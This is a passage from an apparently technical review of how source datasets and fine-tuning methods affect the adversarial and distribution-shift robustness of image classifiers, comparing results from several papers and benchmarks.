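|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 89.78 / 15.70 | 86.02 / 75.44 | 40.28 / 31.56 | 71.52 / 64.49 |
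| NICO | 94.27 / 28.33 | 92.31 / 83.93 | 91.55 / 80.89 | 82.61 / 76.68 |
| Flowers | 91.98 / 27.86 | 86.23 / 77.98 | 90.55 / 71.93 | 81.31 / 77.28 |
| Cars | 81.25 / 18.57 | 61.87 / 45.49 | 70.38 / 44.04 | 65.39 / 59.02 |
| Food | 78.93 / 22.30 | 70.48 / 44.50 | 70.35 / 52.77 | 67.54 / 58.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.54 / 1.34 | 95.78 / 66.10 | 80.68 / 74.53 | 90.88 / 86.93 |
| Alphabet | 99.94 / 2.90 | 99.94 / 99.31 | 99.92 / 99.79 | 99.88 / 99.83 |

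On Pets, adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy by 59.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points, so it gives more correct answers overall if attackers alter more than about 6% of the images. Switching the source from the ImageNet animals to CIFAR-10 gives more correct answers only if attackers alter more than 58% of the images.

Adversarial fine-tuning alone gave a clean accuracy of 40.28% on Pets, well below the 60.62% of a model trained from scratch. Adding it to adversarial pre-training also lowered both clean and robust accuracy on Pets. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was lowest with adversarial pre-training alone, higher with adversarial fine-tuning alone and highest with both. Adversarial fine-tuning may need more data than Pets provides, since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and Pets has about 100. But the amount of data can't fully explain the difference,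 because using both also gave the most robust model on Cars, which has even fewer images per class than Pets.

These robust accuracies are for very small perturbations. PGD-10 badly overestimated the robustness of some models in the same paper, but it is probably less misleading here. Hua and colleagues ran both PGD-10 and AutoAttack on adversarially fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. With full fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 59.1% under PGD-10 and 54.9% under AutoAttack. With linear probing, the figures were 37.3% and 26.6%. Overestimates of that size would not cancel a gain of 60 points.

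### The steepness penalty

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve on adversarial pre-training by penalising steepness, which measures how far a small perturbation can move a backbone's features. After adversarial pre-training, they fine-tuned the model to minimise

average classification loss + λ·LL,

where LL is the steepness on the target images and λ = 500. At each step, a search similar to PGD finds the perturbed images whose features move furthest. The weights then change to reduce both that movement and the ordinary classification error. Adversarial fine-tuning requires the model to give the right answer on perturbed images, whereas this penalty only requires the features to stay nearly the same.

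This method gave the highest robust accuracy on five of the seven targets. Adversarial training at both stages did better on Cars (59.02% against 53.46%) and Food (58.48% against 47.93%). Most of the robustness came from the adversarial pre-training. Adding the penalty raised robust accuracy by 22.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on Cars, but by less than 3.5 on each of the other targets. The researchers did not try the penalty on an ordinary backbone, so whether it could replace adversarial pre-training is unknown.

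Since steepness depends on the scale of the features, a network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking them, without becoming more robust. Testing the CIFAR-10 model with AutoAttack would help check whether the gain is real.

### How much robustness survives fine-tuning

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, robustness from adversarial pre-training survived ordinary full fine-tuning, but studies with larger perturbations have found that it mostly doesn't. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) continued adversarial training on the target. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* examines whether robustness can transfer without the extra computation this requires.

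Researchers divided a robust CIFAR network into 17 blocks and retrained it on unaltered images, starting with only the last block and retraining more blocks in each run. Robustness stayed intact when they retrained only the last blocks, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more. They concluded that the network's robustness lies mainly in its features, which full fine-tuning overwrites.

Their remedy was to add a term to the fine-tuning loss,

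λ·‖z(x) − z₀(x)‖₂,

where z(x) is the model's current list of features for image x and z₀(x) is the list the robust source model gave for it. The larger λ is, the more closely the features must stay to the original ones. They took a robust CIFAR-100 model, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
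| λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07 | 0.61 |
| λ = 0.001 | 86.15 | 4.70 |
| λ = 0.0025 | 81.90 | 15.42 |
| λ = 0.005 | 79.35 | 17.61 |
| Linear probing | 72.05 | 17.70 |

At λ = 0.005, the model was about as robust as with linear probing and 7.3 points more accurate. But adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10, which has plenty of images, gave 87.25% clean and 45.84% robust accuracy, far better than any of these. Transferring robustness made more sense when target images were scarce. With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, linear probing on a robust ImageNet backbone beat adversarial fine-tuning on both clean and robust accuracy, though adversarial fine-tuning gave the more robust model when there were more images.

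Hua and colleagues later found the same loss in a modern network, a Swin transformer (a type of vision transformer) adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet. They adapted it in four ways. The cells give clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 8/255, both in percent.

| Adaptation | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 87.89 / 0.16 | 98.66 / 0.92 |
| Ordinary linear probing | 85.01 / 47.10 | 90.33 / 21.91 |
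| Adversarial full fine-tuning | 77.35 / 49.13 | 93.02 / 59.12 |
| Adversarial linear probing | 81.79 / 54.47 | 84.16 / 37.30 |

These results probably differ from Zhang and colleagues' mostly because ε is 16 times larger here. A fine-tuned model may keep enough of its source's robustness to withstand a change of half a level but not one of eight levels. The networks and training settings also differed, so it would be useful to test the same models at both values of ε.

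Linear probing was the least robust option with an ordinary backbone, but with an adversarially trained one it kept far more robustness than ordinary full fine-tuning. On Caltech-256, linear probing without adversarial training on the target came within about two points of the robustness of adversarial full fine-tuning and had higher clean accuracy. It did much worse on CIFAR-10, probably because the frozen features did not suit those images.

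Before any adversarial training, users can compare the accuracy of ordinary linear probing and ordinary full fine-tuning. This takes little compute and can help predict which method will be more robust when trained adversarially. Across 51 models, adversarial linear probing tended to be more robust than adversarial full fine-tuning when the two ordinary methods were about equally accurate (a correlation of 0.90).

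Hua and colleagues also combined the two methods, training the final layer adversarially before adversarially fine-tuning the whole network. Compared with starting from a random final layer, this raised average clean accuracy over five targets from 76.3% to 84.0% and average robust accuracy from 40.0% to 46.3%. Much of the gain came from Stanford Dogs, where the backbone had an unusual advantage because the pictures come from ImageNet. Without Dogs, clean accuracy rose by 3.2 points and robust accuracy by 2.6.

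### Robust sources and clean accuracy

Adversarial pre-training lowers a model's accuracy on the source dataset, but Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that it usually does not lower accuracy on the target. They compared robust and ordinary ImageNet models on 12 targets, choosing the best network and the best pre-training ε for each. With linear probing, the robust source gave the higher average accuracy on all 12, including 95.5% against 81.3% on CIFAR-10. With full fine-tuning, it was 3.0 points ahead on CIFAR-100. On the other 11 targets, the two sources were within 1.4 points of each other, with the robust one usually slightly ahead.

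Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 14,400 fine-tuned models in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020). The robust source model helped most when there were few target images and when the target dataset looked least like ImageNet, as with house numbers or handwritten Japanese characters.

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, also found that the robust source's advantage grew with the distance between source and target. When they retrained little more than the final layer of an ImageNet model, accuracy on SVHN, the house-number dataset, was 76.9% with the robust source and 50.5% with the ordinary one. On Dogs, it was 66.3% with the robust source and 88.4% with the ordinary one. They suggest that an ordinary model discards information irrelevant to its source task, while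 a robust one keeps more of it available for other tasks. With CIFAR-100 as the source, full fine-tuning nearly eliminated the gap, which shrank from 15 points to 0.03 on SVHN.

The results for Cars conflict. With a frozen backbone, the robust source was 6.8 points ahead in Salman and colleagues' experiment and 9.7 points behind in Terzi and colleagues'. The most likely reason is a difference in the strength of the adversarial pre-training. Terzi and colleagues used only ε = 3 for ImageNet, where ε limits the length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, changes each pixel value by about two levels out of 255. Salman and colleagues chose ε separately for each target. The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but around a tenth as large for most of the others.

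Salman and colleagues suspected that fine detail explains this pattern, because a backbone trained to ignore small changes may also ignore the small differences between car models. To test this, they shrank all the target images to 32 pixels square and enlarged them again. ε then affected the targets in much the same way. This weakens the case that distance itself matters, since many of Terzi and colleagues' distant targets, such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, also have tiny images.

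It may also explain why adversarial pre-training lowered clean accuracy on Cars by 19 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A smaller pre-training ε might have avoided most of that loss but would probably have given less robustness. Salman and colleagues' main results cover only clean accuracy after transfer, so they don't show whether the ε best for accuracy leaves any useful robustness.

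### Adversarial fine-tuning from ordinary models

Most public models are not adversarially pre-trained, so many users would have to add robustness during fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues found this much harder than starting from a robust model. After adversarial full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, a vision transformer had 71.0% clean and 36.7% robust accuracy if it started from a robust ImageNet model, and 52.8% and 25.9% if it started from an ordinary one. Methods that train only a small set of weights sometimes failed completely. For example, LoRA on an ordinary Swin transformer reached 0.3% clean accuracy.

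A much larger source dataset did not make up for this. CLIP, which learns by matching web images to their captions, reached only 37.2% clean and 5.3% robust accuracy in the same test.

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* offers a possible explanation for why adversarial fine-tuning did so badly on Pets. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy starts to rise in the first epoch (one pass through the training data). When the researchers fine-tuned a model adversarially for 50 epochs at ε = 4/255, it learned almost nothing until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, about epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. The longer the delay, the more clean accuracy the model lost. The researchers think that strong perturbations distort useful pre-trained features before the model has adapted them to the new task.

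Their solution, ε-scheduling, is to introduce the perturbations gradually. If the final size is ε_g, then at epoch t the training uses

- ε = 0 for t < 12,
- ε = ε_g·(t − 12)/25 for 12 ≤ t < 37,
- ε = ε_g from epoch 37 onward.

The model learns the task first and becomes robust afterwards. Raising ε gradually matters because switching straight from zero to the full value usually made accuracy collapse. The table shows clean accuracy (%) and robust accuracy (%) under a ten-step version of PGD for three versions of ConvNeXt, a modern image network, at ε = 4/255.

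| Pre-training | ε during fine-tuning | Aircraft | Caltech-256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with class labels | Fixed | 7.60 / 4.50 | 83.27 / 61.54 | 69.60 / 43.20 |
| Ordinary, with class labels | Rising | 78.40 / 38.00 | 89.41 / 61.45 | 88.90 / 57.70 |
| CLIP | Fixed | 3.10 / 2.50 | 61.76 / 42.13 | 2.80 / 1.60 |
| CLIP | Rising | 81.70 / 50.70 | 81.19 / 52.68 | 90.90 / 74.10 |
| Adversarial | Fixed | 78.30 / 62.00 | 85.20 / 67.11 | 86.10 / 68.40 |

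Over six ordinary backbones and five targets, the schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 cases. A fixed ε gave better robust accuracy in 9 cases at 4/255 and 2 at 8/255. The schedule also gave higher expected robustness in every case, which is the researchers' term for average accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to ε_g. Unlike the decline ratio, this measure isn't divided by clean accuracy, so it doesn't make inaccurate models look more robust than they are.

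Starting from a robust model still helps. On Aircraft, the adversarially pre-trained ConvNeXt matched the clean accuracy of the ordinary ConvNeXt on the rising schedule and was 24 points more robust. But a robust starting model is not essential, since on Cars, CLIP with the rising schedule beat the adversarially pre-trained ConvNeXt on both clean accuracy and robustness.

The researchers compared CLIP with pre-training on class labels in ten cases, using both ConvNeXt and a vision transformer on five targets. CLIP gave lower robust accuracy in nine of the ten with a fixed ε, but higher robust accuracy in seven with the schedule. So a source that looks bad for robustness under one fine-tuning method can look good under another, and Hua and colleagues' result for CLIP may be due more to fixed-ε training than to the size of the source. However, CLIP also uses a different training method, so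 these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the dataset.

### Stopping early and training fewer weights

Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early or changing fewer weights might improve robustness with less compute than adversarial training. Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on both. They fine-tuned their ImageNet vision transformer with seven methods, without adversarial training, and attacked it repeatedly during fine-tuning at ε = 1/255.

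Stopping training on Caltech-256 when robust accuracy peaks, around step 400, would keep it at about 25% instead of the final 10%. Robust accuracy fell sharply on Caltech-256, Stanford Dogs and a set of bird species while clean accuracy gained its last ten points or so, but on CIFAR-10 it stayed fairly stable during the last two points of clean accuracy gain. If stopping early lowers clean accuracy by 10 points and raises robust accuracy by 15, it improves overall accuracy only when attackers alter more than 40% of the images. The user also has to attack the model during training to find the peak, since clean accuracy keeps rising past it.

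To compare the methods, Li and colleagues plotted each model's clean and robust accuracy at every measured step and kept the points that no other step beat on both. They then calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means that the method offers better trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
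| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit trains only the final layer and the constants that each layer adds to its outputs. Compacter inserts small trainable modules. Li and colleagues recommend BitFit for simple targets and Compacter for complex ones, but BitFit was within 0.01 of Compacter on all three complex targets and far ahead on CIFAR-10, so on these figures BitFit is the safer default. Li and colleagues also suggest that accuracy and robustness are better balanced by methods that change the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate different areas of an image. The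 table barely supports this, since LoRA and Adapter both did worse than full fine-tuning on Caltech-256.

None of these choices makes an ordinary model robust. Even at its peak, the Caltech-256 model misclassified three-quarters of the images when each pixel value could change by one level. A linear probe on Hua and colleagues' robust Swin transformer still classified 47% of images correctly on the same dataset with changes of up to eight levels. Early stopping can only preserve robustness that the model has at some point during fine-tuning, and a model that starts from an ordinary backbone never has much.

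Early stopping might be more useful with a robust backbone, which has much more robustness to lose. A user could train the final layer first, then unfreeze the other weights and stop before most of the robustness is gone. Li and colleagues list adversarially trained models as future work, and nobody seems to have tracked the robustness of one through ordinary fine-tuning in the same detail.

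## Benchmarks across many pre-trained models

Several benchmarks compare dozens of published backbones. They cover modern networks and very large source datasets, which the two-source experiment did not. But the published models were not built to test the effect of the source dataset, and models with different sources usually differ in architecture, size and training recipe too.

Of the 40 backbones in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, all seven small ones (5 to 10 million parameters) were pre-trained only on ImageNet-1k, and every backbone pre-trained on a larger dataset is medium-sized or large. Averaging results by source dataset would therefore attribute any effect of the larger networks to the larger datasets. Comparing versions of a single architecture pre-trained on different datasets is more informative about the sources than the overall rankings, because it removes differences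 in architecture and size, though the training recipes may still differ.

### Forty backbones on six small targets

The researchers adapted each backbone to six datasets with between 1,020 and 6,922 training images. Five contain ordinary photographs, such as aircraft and pets, and one contains aerial images of land. Training was always adversarial, at ε = 4/255, with either the standard adversarial loss or a loss called TRADES:

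L(f(x), y) + KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far the perturbation δ moves the model's predicted probabilities. The researchers used both losses with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, 5 epochs of full fine-tuning, and 50 epochs of linear probing, giving 1,440 configurations in all.

They then measured accuracy under five conditions: unaltered images, common corruptions such as blur and snow, and AutoAttack with three ways of limiting the perturbation. The sum score adds the accuracies over all five conditions and six targets, so it can be at most 30. The best score was 19.79, an average accuracy of 66%. It came from ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network, pre-trained with labels on ImageNet-22k and fully fine-tuned for 50 epochs with TRADES.

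Two of the five conditions involve no attacker, so they account for 12 of the 30 possible points. A source dataset that raised accuracy by ten percentage points in those two conditions, but not under attack, would add 1.2 to the score.

### The same architecture with different sources

Four architectures have versions pre-trained with class labels on ImageNet-1k, on ImageNet-22k (also called ImageNet-21k), and on both in sequence. The table gives their sum scores after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, listing the scores for TRADES before those for the standard adversarial loss.

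| Network | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-22k | 22k, then 1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base | 16.42 / 14.39 | 19.79 / 15.99 | 17.02 / 15.13 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 15.60 / 14.19 | 15.07 / 13.12 | 16.49 / 8.97 |
| ViT-base | 12.50 / 11.31 | 9.20 / 8.74 | 7.77 / 7.51 |
| ViT-small | 9.14 / 2.74 | 8.26 / 6.48 | 8.69 / 6.10 |

The larger source, ImageNet-22k, gives clearly better results for ConvNeXt-base but clearly worse results for ViT-base, a vision transformer of similar size. It scores higher in three of the eight comparisons between ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-22k alone, and the average difference is 0.04 points out of 30. The benchmark's best result is therefore poor evidence that ImageNet-22k is generally the better source.

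Many of these differences may also be noise. The 7,200 published measurements amount to exactly five per configuration, so each configuration was run only once. The search for good training settings was limited to 140 minutes per configuration, which may have been too little for some. For ConvNeXt-tiny with both sources in sequence, changing the loss lowers the score from 16.49 to 8.97. By comparison, the gap between the best and worst source for that network under TRADES is only 1.42, or about five points of average accuracy.

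The type of fine-tuning also matters. ImageNet-22k beats ImageNet-1k in only two of the eight comparisons after 5 epochs of full fine-tuning, but in six of the eight with linear probing. Linear probing keeps the backbone frozen, so the model can use only the features it learned in pre-training, and a broader source may help more there. Most of these scores are very low, though, so I would not conclude much from small gaps between models.

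Results for models pre-trained on web images are also mixed. With TRADES and 50 epochs, a ConvNeXt-base trained by CLIP on LAION-2B scored 19.40, close to the ImageNet-22k version. Among models trained further on ImageNet before the robust fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-base scored 4.8 points lower and ViT-base 2.4 points higher. With the same network and CLIP method, the model trained on LAION-2B scored 19.40 and the one trained on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset selected for attractive images, scored 18.24. The model trained on the larger source also scored 0.91 points higher with the standard loss.

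### When adversarially pre-trained backbones win

Five of the 40 backbones had adversarial pre-training on ImageNet-1k. One of them ranked first after 5 epochs of full fine-tuning, and another ranked first with linear probing. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of the five ranked ninth. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* concludes that robust pre-training is clearly the best choice when compute is limited.

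That conclusion depends partly on how the researchers ranked the models. For their main ranking, the Borda score, they ranked all 80 combinations of backbone and loss separately for each target and condition, then added up the places. With linear probing, the adversarially pre-trained backbones took the top eight places, but an EfficientNet with a sum score of 0.54 came tenth. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image would score about 0.55 on these six targets. Its accuracy doesn't drop under attack, so it can outrank an accurate model whose accuracy falls to zero, both by Borda score and by decline ratio.

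By sum score, adversarially pre-trained backbones still rank first in both low-compute settings, with 7.73 after short fine-tuning and 9.13 with linear probing, but ordinary backbones take the next three places in linear probing. Each of the five robust backbones has an ordinary counterpart with the same architecture and source, which gives ten pairs across the two loss functions. The robust version does better in six pairs with linear probing, four after 5 epochs and five after 50. Robust pre-training helped ResNet-50 in every setting and ViT-base in none. A user with little compute should probably include a robust backbone among the candidates, but can't assume it will be the best.

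None of these low-compute results is close to the best result from long fine-tuning. A sum score of 9.13 corresponds to an average accuracy of 30%, less than half of the 66% that ConvNeXt-base reached.

The researchers also report that robust backbones did best when the fine-tuning loss differed from the pre-training loss. All five robust backbones had used the standard adversarial loss in pre-training, so the different loss was always TRADES. TRADES also did better overall for ordinary backbones, so the finding may only reflect that TRADES is generally the better loss for fine-tuning.

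### Ordinary fine-tuning under small perturbations

Adversarial fine-tuning pushes a model away from non-robust features, so the 40-backbone benchmark is weak evidence of how a source dataset affects a model without adversarial training. An older paper, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti et al., 2021), is more useful for that. It compares eight networks, each pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M, a Google dataset of 300 million images. All the models had ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. The researchers attacked them with eight-step PGD at ε = 1/255 on 1,000 test images. The cells give clean and robust accuracy in percent.

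| Network (millions of parameters) | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (86) | 73.0 / 17.2 | 81.1 / 15.9 | 81.2 / 9.5 |
| ViT-B/16 (86) | 77.8 / 14.3 | 83.4 / 10.3 | 85.6 / 5.4 |
| ViT-L/32 (307) | 71.5 / 16.0 | 81.9 / 24.7 | 86.7 / 17.6 |
| ViT-L/16 (307) | 75.4 / 13.0 | 85.3 / 16.2 | 86.4 / 19.7 |
| ResNet-101x1 (45) | 77.4 / 2.0 | 82.1 / 10.5 | 82.2 / 8.1 |
| ResNet-50x3 (207) | 80.6 / 4.8 | 84.4 / 13.0 | 83.9 / 13.4 |
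| ResNet-101x3 (401) | 80.2 / 7.3 | 85.8 / 14.4 | 86.1 / 19.5 |
| ResNet-152x4 (965) | 80.0 / 10.5 | 84.6 / 13.9 | 86.1 / 17.9 |

Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that larger source datasets improve adversarial robustness. This holds for six of the eight networks, whichever larger source is compared with ImageNet-1k, but the two base-sized transformers became less robust. For ViT-B/16, moving from ImageNet-1k to JFT-300M raised clean accuracy by 7.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by 8.9 points, a drop too large to be chance with 1,000 images. The two-source experiment showed the same pattern.

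Among the transformers, the larger source datasets made the smaller networks less robust and the larger ones more robust, as Jiaming Zhang and colleagues' capacity hypothesis would predict. The ResNets don't fit the hypothesis, because both larger datasets made ResNet-101x1 more robust even though it has about half as many parameters as ViT-B/16. If capacity matters, parameter count alone doesn't measure it.

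The attack was fairly weak. Its steps were an eighth of a level each, so a pixel could reach the full one-level change only if all eight steps went in the same direction. A stronger attack might change some of the comparisons. The target dataset is also unusual, because ImageNet-1k is large and its images resemble those in ImageNet-21k. The models in the first column had no separate source dataset, so the table mostly compares extra pre-training with none.

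*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack over a range of ε and also found no consistent effect. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k made ViT and ConvNeXt models more robust on ImageNet but Swin transformers less robust. The ViT result disagrees with the fall in robustness for ViT-B/16 above. Differences in training recipe or attack could explain the disagreement, which shows that one can infer little from a single published checkpoint.

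Starting weights hardly affected robust accuracy when Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a Swin-base network on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 57.4% from ImageNet-21k weights and 57.3% from random weights, although the pre-trained model learned faster. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) likewise reports no additional benefit from starting with an ImageNet-21k model. Long adversarial training on more than a million images probably removes most of the source's effect. Training on a few thousand images cannot do this as easily, so the choice of backbone may matter more for small target datasets.

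### Scaling across 36 models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of source dataset sizes, with 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors. This is nearly the same as the decline ratio, so it also doesn't account for how many images the model classified correctly before the attack.

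Fitting a line for each factor separately, they found that the success rate falls by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. But the models with more data also tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. Fitting both factors together gives

success rate = −0.46·log₁₀(images) − 12.53·log₁₀(parameters) + 137.67.

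The estimated effect of data shrinks by about 85% in the joint equation. In this group of models, ten times more data goes with about 1.6 times more parameters. By the joint equation, those extra parameters lower the success rate by 2.7 points, and the data itself lowers it by only 0.46 points. Over the whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the first estimate implies that data lowers the success rate by 13.5 points, while the joint equation implies 2.0.

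The second estimate is also flawed, because it ignores data quality. Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted separate lines to models trained on web-crawled images and models trained on other images. Within each group, the success rate fell by about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in data, but the web-crawled group was nearly seven points worse at any given size. The largest datasets come from the web, so combining the groups understates the benefit of additional data within each group. However, the separate lines do not adjust for model size, so 4.4 is probably too high.

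Two pairs of models with nearly identical networks suggest that the joint equation underestimates the benefit of more data, though two pairs are not many. The average attack success rate was 27.1% for a CLIP model trained on 400 million images and 24.3% for one trained on 2.5 billion images chosen by the same method, a drop of about 3.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in data. For BEiTv2, a transformer first trained without labels, adding ImageNet-21k before the final training on ImageNet-1k reduced the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%.

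The quality of the pre-training data could matter as much as its quantity. The best model was the largest DINOv2, which learned without labels from a curated set of 142 million images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse. DINOv2's size, 1.1 billion parameters, explains part of its result, but the joint equation predicts about 20% for a model with its size and amount of data. Curation or the training method may account for the other ten points.

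These results concern robustness to fixed image changes, not to adversarial attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues changed colours, laid geometric patterns over the images, pasted objects onto new backgrounds, and used standard sets of corrupted and artistic images. The changes are plainly visible, have no size limit, and are the same for every model, rather than chosen to do a particular model the most harm. The test images were from ImageNet or showed ImageNet classes, and the researchers did not fine-tune the models on a new target. They recommend checking whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

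### The 2026 evaluation

John and Behmanush used gradient-based attacks on fine-tuned models, but with ImageNet as the only source. Their attacks also seem to have gone wrong. They varied ε from 0.001 to 0.5, presumably with pixel values between 0 and 1. At 0.5, an attacker can make every image plain grey, so no classifier should beat guessing. Yet MobileNet's accuracy on handwritten digits never fell below 69.6% under PGD, while FGSM, a weaker attack, reduced it to 10.2%.

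The results at the mildest settings also look wrong. ResNet-50 classified 92.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but at most 51.2% with random noise, even though the smallest ε is about a quarter of one pixel intensity level and should have almost no effect. The highest accuracies under FGSM and PGD were also close to 50%, so something other than the attacks, such as a mistake in preparing the images, probably caused most of the drop. These figures are a poor basis for choosing a backbone.

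### Whether the benchmarks contradict the two-source result

In the 40-backbone study, every model is fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks, and the 36-model study does not search for small perturbations that cause errors. A rich source dataset could therefore do well in both benchmarks and still leave an ordinarily fine-tuned model more vulnerable to such attacks.

The results from Bhojanapalli and colleagues are relevant to the claim because their models were fine-tuned in the ordinary way and tested with small perturbations. Most of the networks became more accurate and more robust with a larger source, which contradicts the claim as a general rule. The results don't refute the original experiment, which used small target datasets and two sources of equal size. A larger source in these benchmarks has both more images and more classes, and the extra images might help enough to hide any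 harm from the extra classes.

The same change of source dataset often helped one network and hurt another. For someone choosing a backbone, this variation between architectures matters more than the average effect, because neither "larger" nor "poorer" is a safe rule for picking a source without testing the actual model.

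## Source data and robustness to natural shifts and misleading cues

Most users will never face an attacker, but nearly all will run their model on images that differ somewhat from its training data. The experiments comparing source datasets under these natural shifts are better controlled than the adversarial ones, and they mostly favour larger sources with more detailed labels. The main exceptions come from models pre-trained on billions of web images and from medical scans.

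### Effective robustness

A model that does better on ordinary test images usually does better on shifted ones too. To see whether a model copes with the shift itself, researchers fit a line β to many reference models, which predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on ordinary ones. Then

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on ordinary images).

Suppose reference models with 70% ordinary accuracy typically get 50% on shifted images. A new model with the same ordinary accuracy that gets 56% on shifted images has an effective robustness of 6 points. If reference models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically get 58% on shifted images, a new model that matches both figures has an effective robustness of zero, although it gets more shifted images right than the first model. Like the decline ratio, effective robustness is useful for finding causes but not for choosing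 a model.

*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* uses effective robustness to compare source datasets. The target dataset, iWildCam, contains photographs of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras in the wild. The ordinary test images come from the same cameras as the training images, and the shifted ones come from other cameras. The researchers scored models by macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false detections and gives rare species as much weight as common ones. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet had clearly higher effective robustness than networks trained from scratch. To find out why, the researchers changed one property of the source at a time.

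| Change to the source | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Fewer images | Fell; 25,000 images still clearly beat training from scratch, but 5,000 did not |
| 1,000 ImageNet labels merged into broader ones | Fell slightly at 232 labels and again at 17; even 5 labels beat training from scratch |
| More classes with fewer images in each (60,000 images in total) | No difference |
| 600 classes of objects instead of 400 classes of animals | No difference |
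| iNaturalist instead of ImageNet, with equal numbers of images | No difference |
| Computer-generated fractals instead of photographs | Fell, but still beat training from scratch |

The number of images mattered most, though 25,000 is only about a fifth as many as in the iWildCam training set. The result for objects and animals is surprising because the target contains only animals. Animals in the object photographs don't explain it, since only about 1% of a sample of ImageNet images had both object and animal labels. The source images did need to look roughly like photographs. Images generated by Stable Diffusion worked as well as real ones at 150,000 images and slightly less well at a million.

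The experiment with merged labels is close to a test of semantic richness, which the adversarial research lacks. More detailed labels helped a little, as the theory of label granularity predicts. The experiment did not include adversarial attacks, so it doesn't show whether the extra detail also made the models easier to fool.

These findings may not hold for other targets. On fMoW, a satellite image dataset, pre-trained models and models trained from scratch follow the same line. More pre-training data also stopped helping at some point. On iWildCam, CLIP models trained on up to 400 million images had about the same effective robustness as models pre-trained on ImageNet.

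*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) covers more kinds of shift. ImageNet pre-training raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 62.4% to 81.5% on datasets with controlled shifts and from 53.9% to 61.6% on real-world ones. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues used the same network and source with different targets, but found that pre-training lowered accuracy under their main attack on all seven.

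### Robustness lost in fine-tuning

A pre-trained model may already recognise objects in sketches or from odd angles, and fine-tuning can destroy this ability. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* introduces a benchmark for this, ImageNet-RIB. It uses eight datasets that show ImageNet classes in other forms, such as cartoons, sketches, blurred photographs and unusual viewpoints. The researchers fine-tune a model on one dataset, i, and test it on the other seven. The robustness improvement is

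RI = average over j ≠ i of [accuracy on j after fine-tuning − accuracy on j before].

Repeating this with each of the eight as the target and averaging the results gives the mean robustness improvement (mRI). The table shows results for ViT-B/16. All the models were trained further on ImageNet-1K before the test. AugReg is a training recipe with extra image alterations and regularization. "OpenAI" is OpenAI's private set of 400 million captioned images.

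| Source | Average accuracy before (%) | mRI (points) | Average accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, AugReg | 42.7 | +1.3 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-21K | 50.1 | −0.1 | 50.0 |
| ImageNet-21K, AugReg | 57.8 | −5.5 | 52.3 |
| OpenAI | 60.6 | −38.0 | 22.6 |
| LAION-2B | 61.5 | −38.1 | 23.4 |

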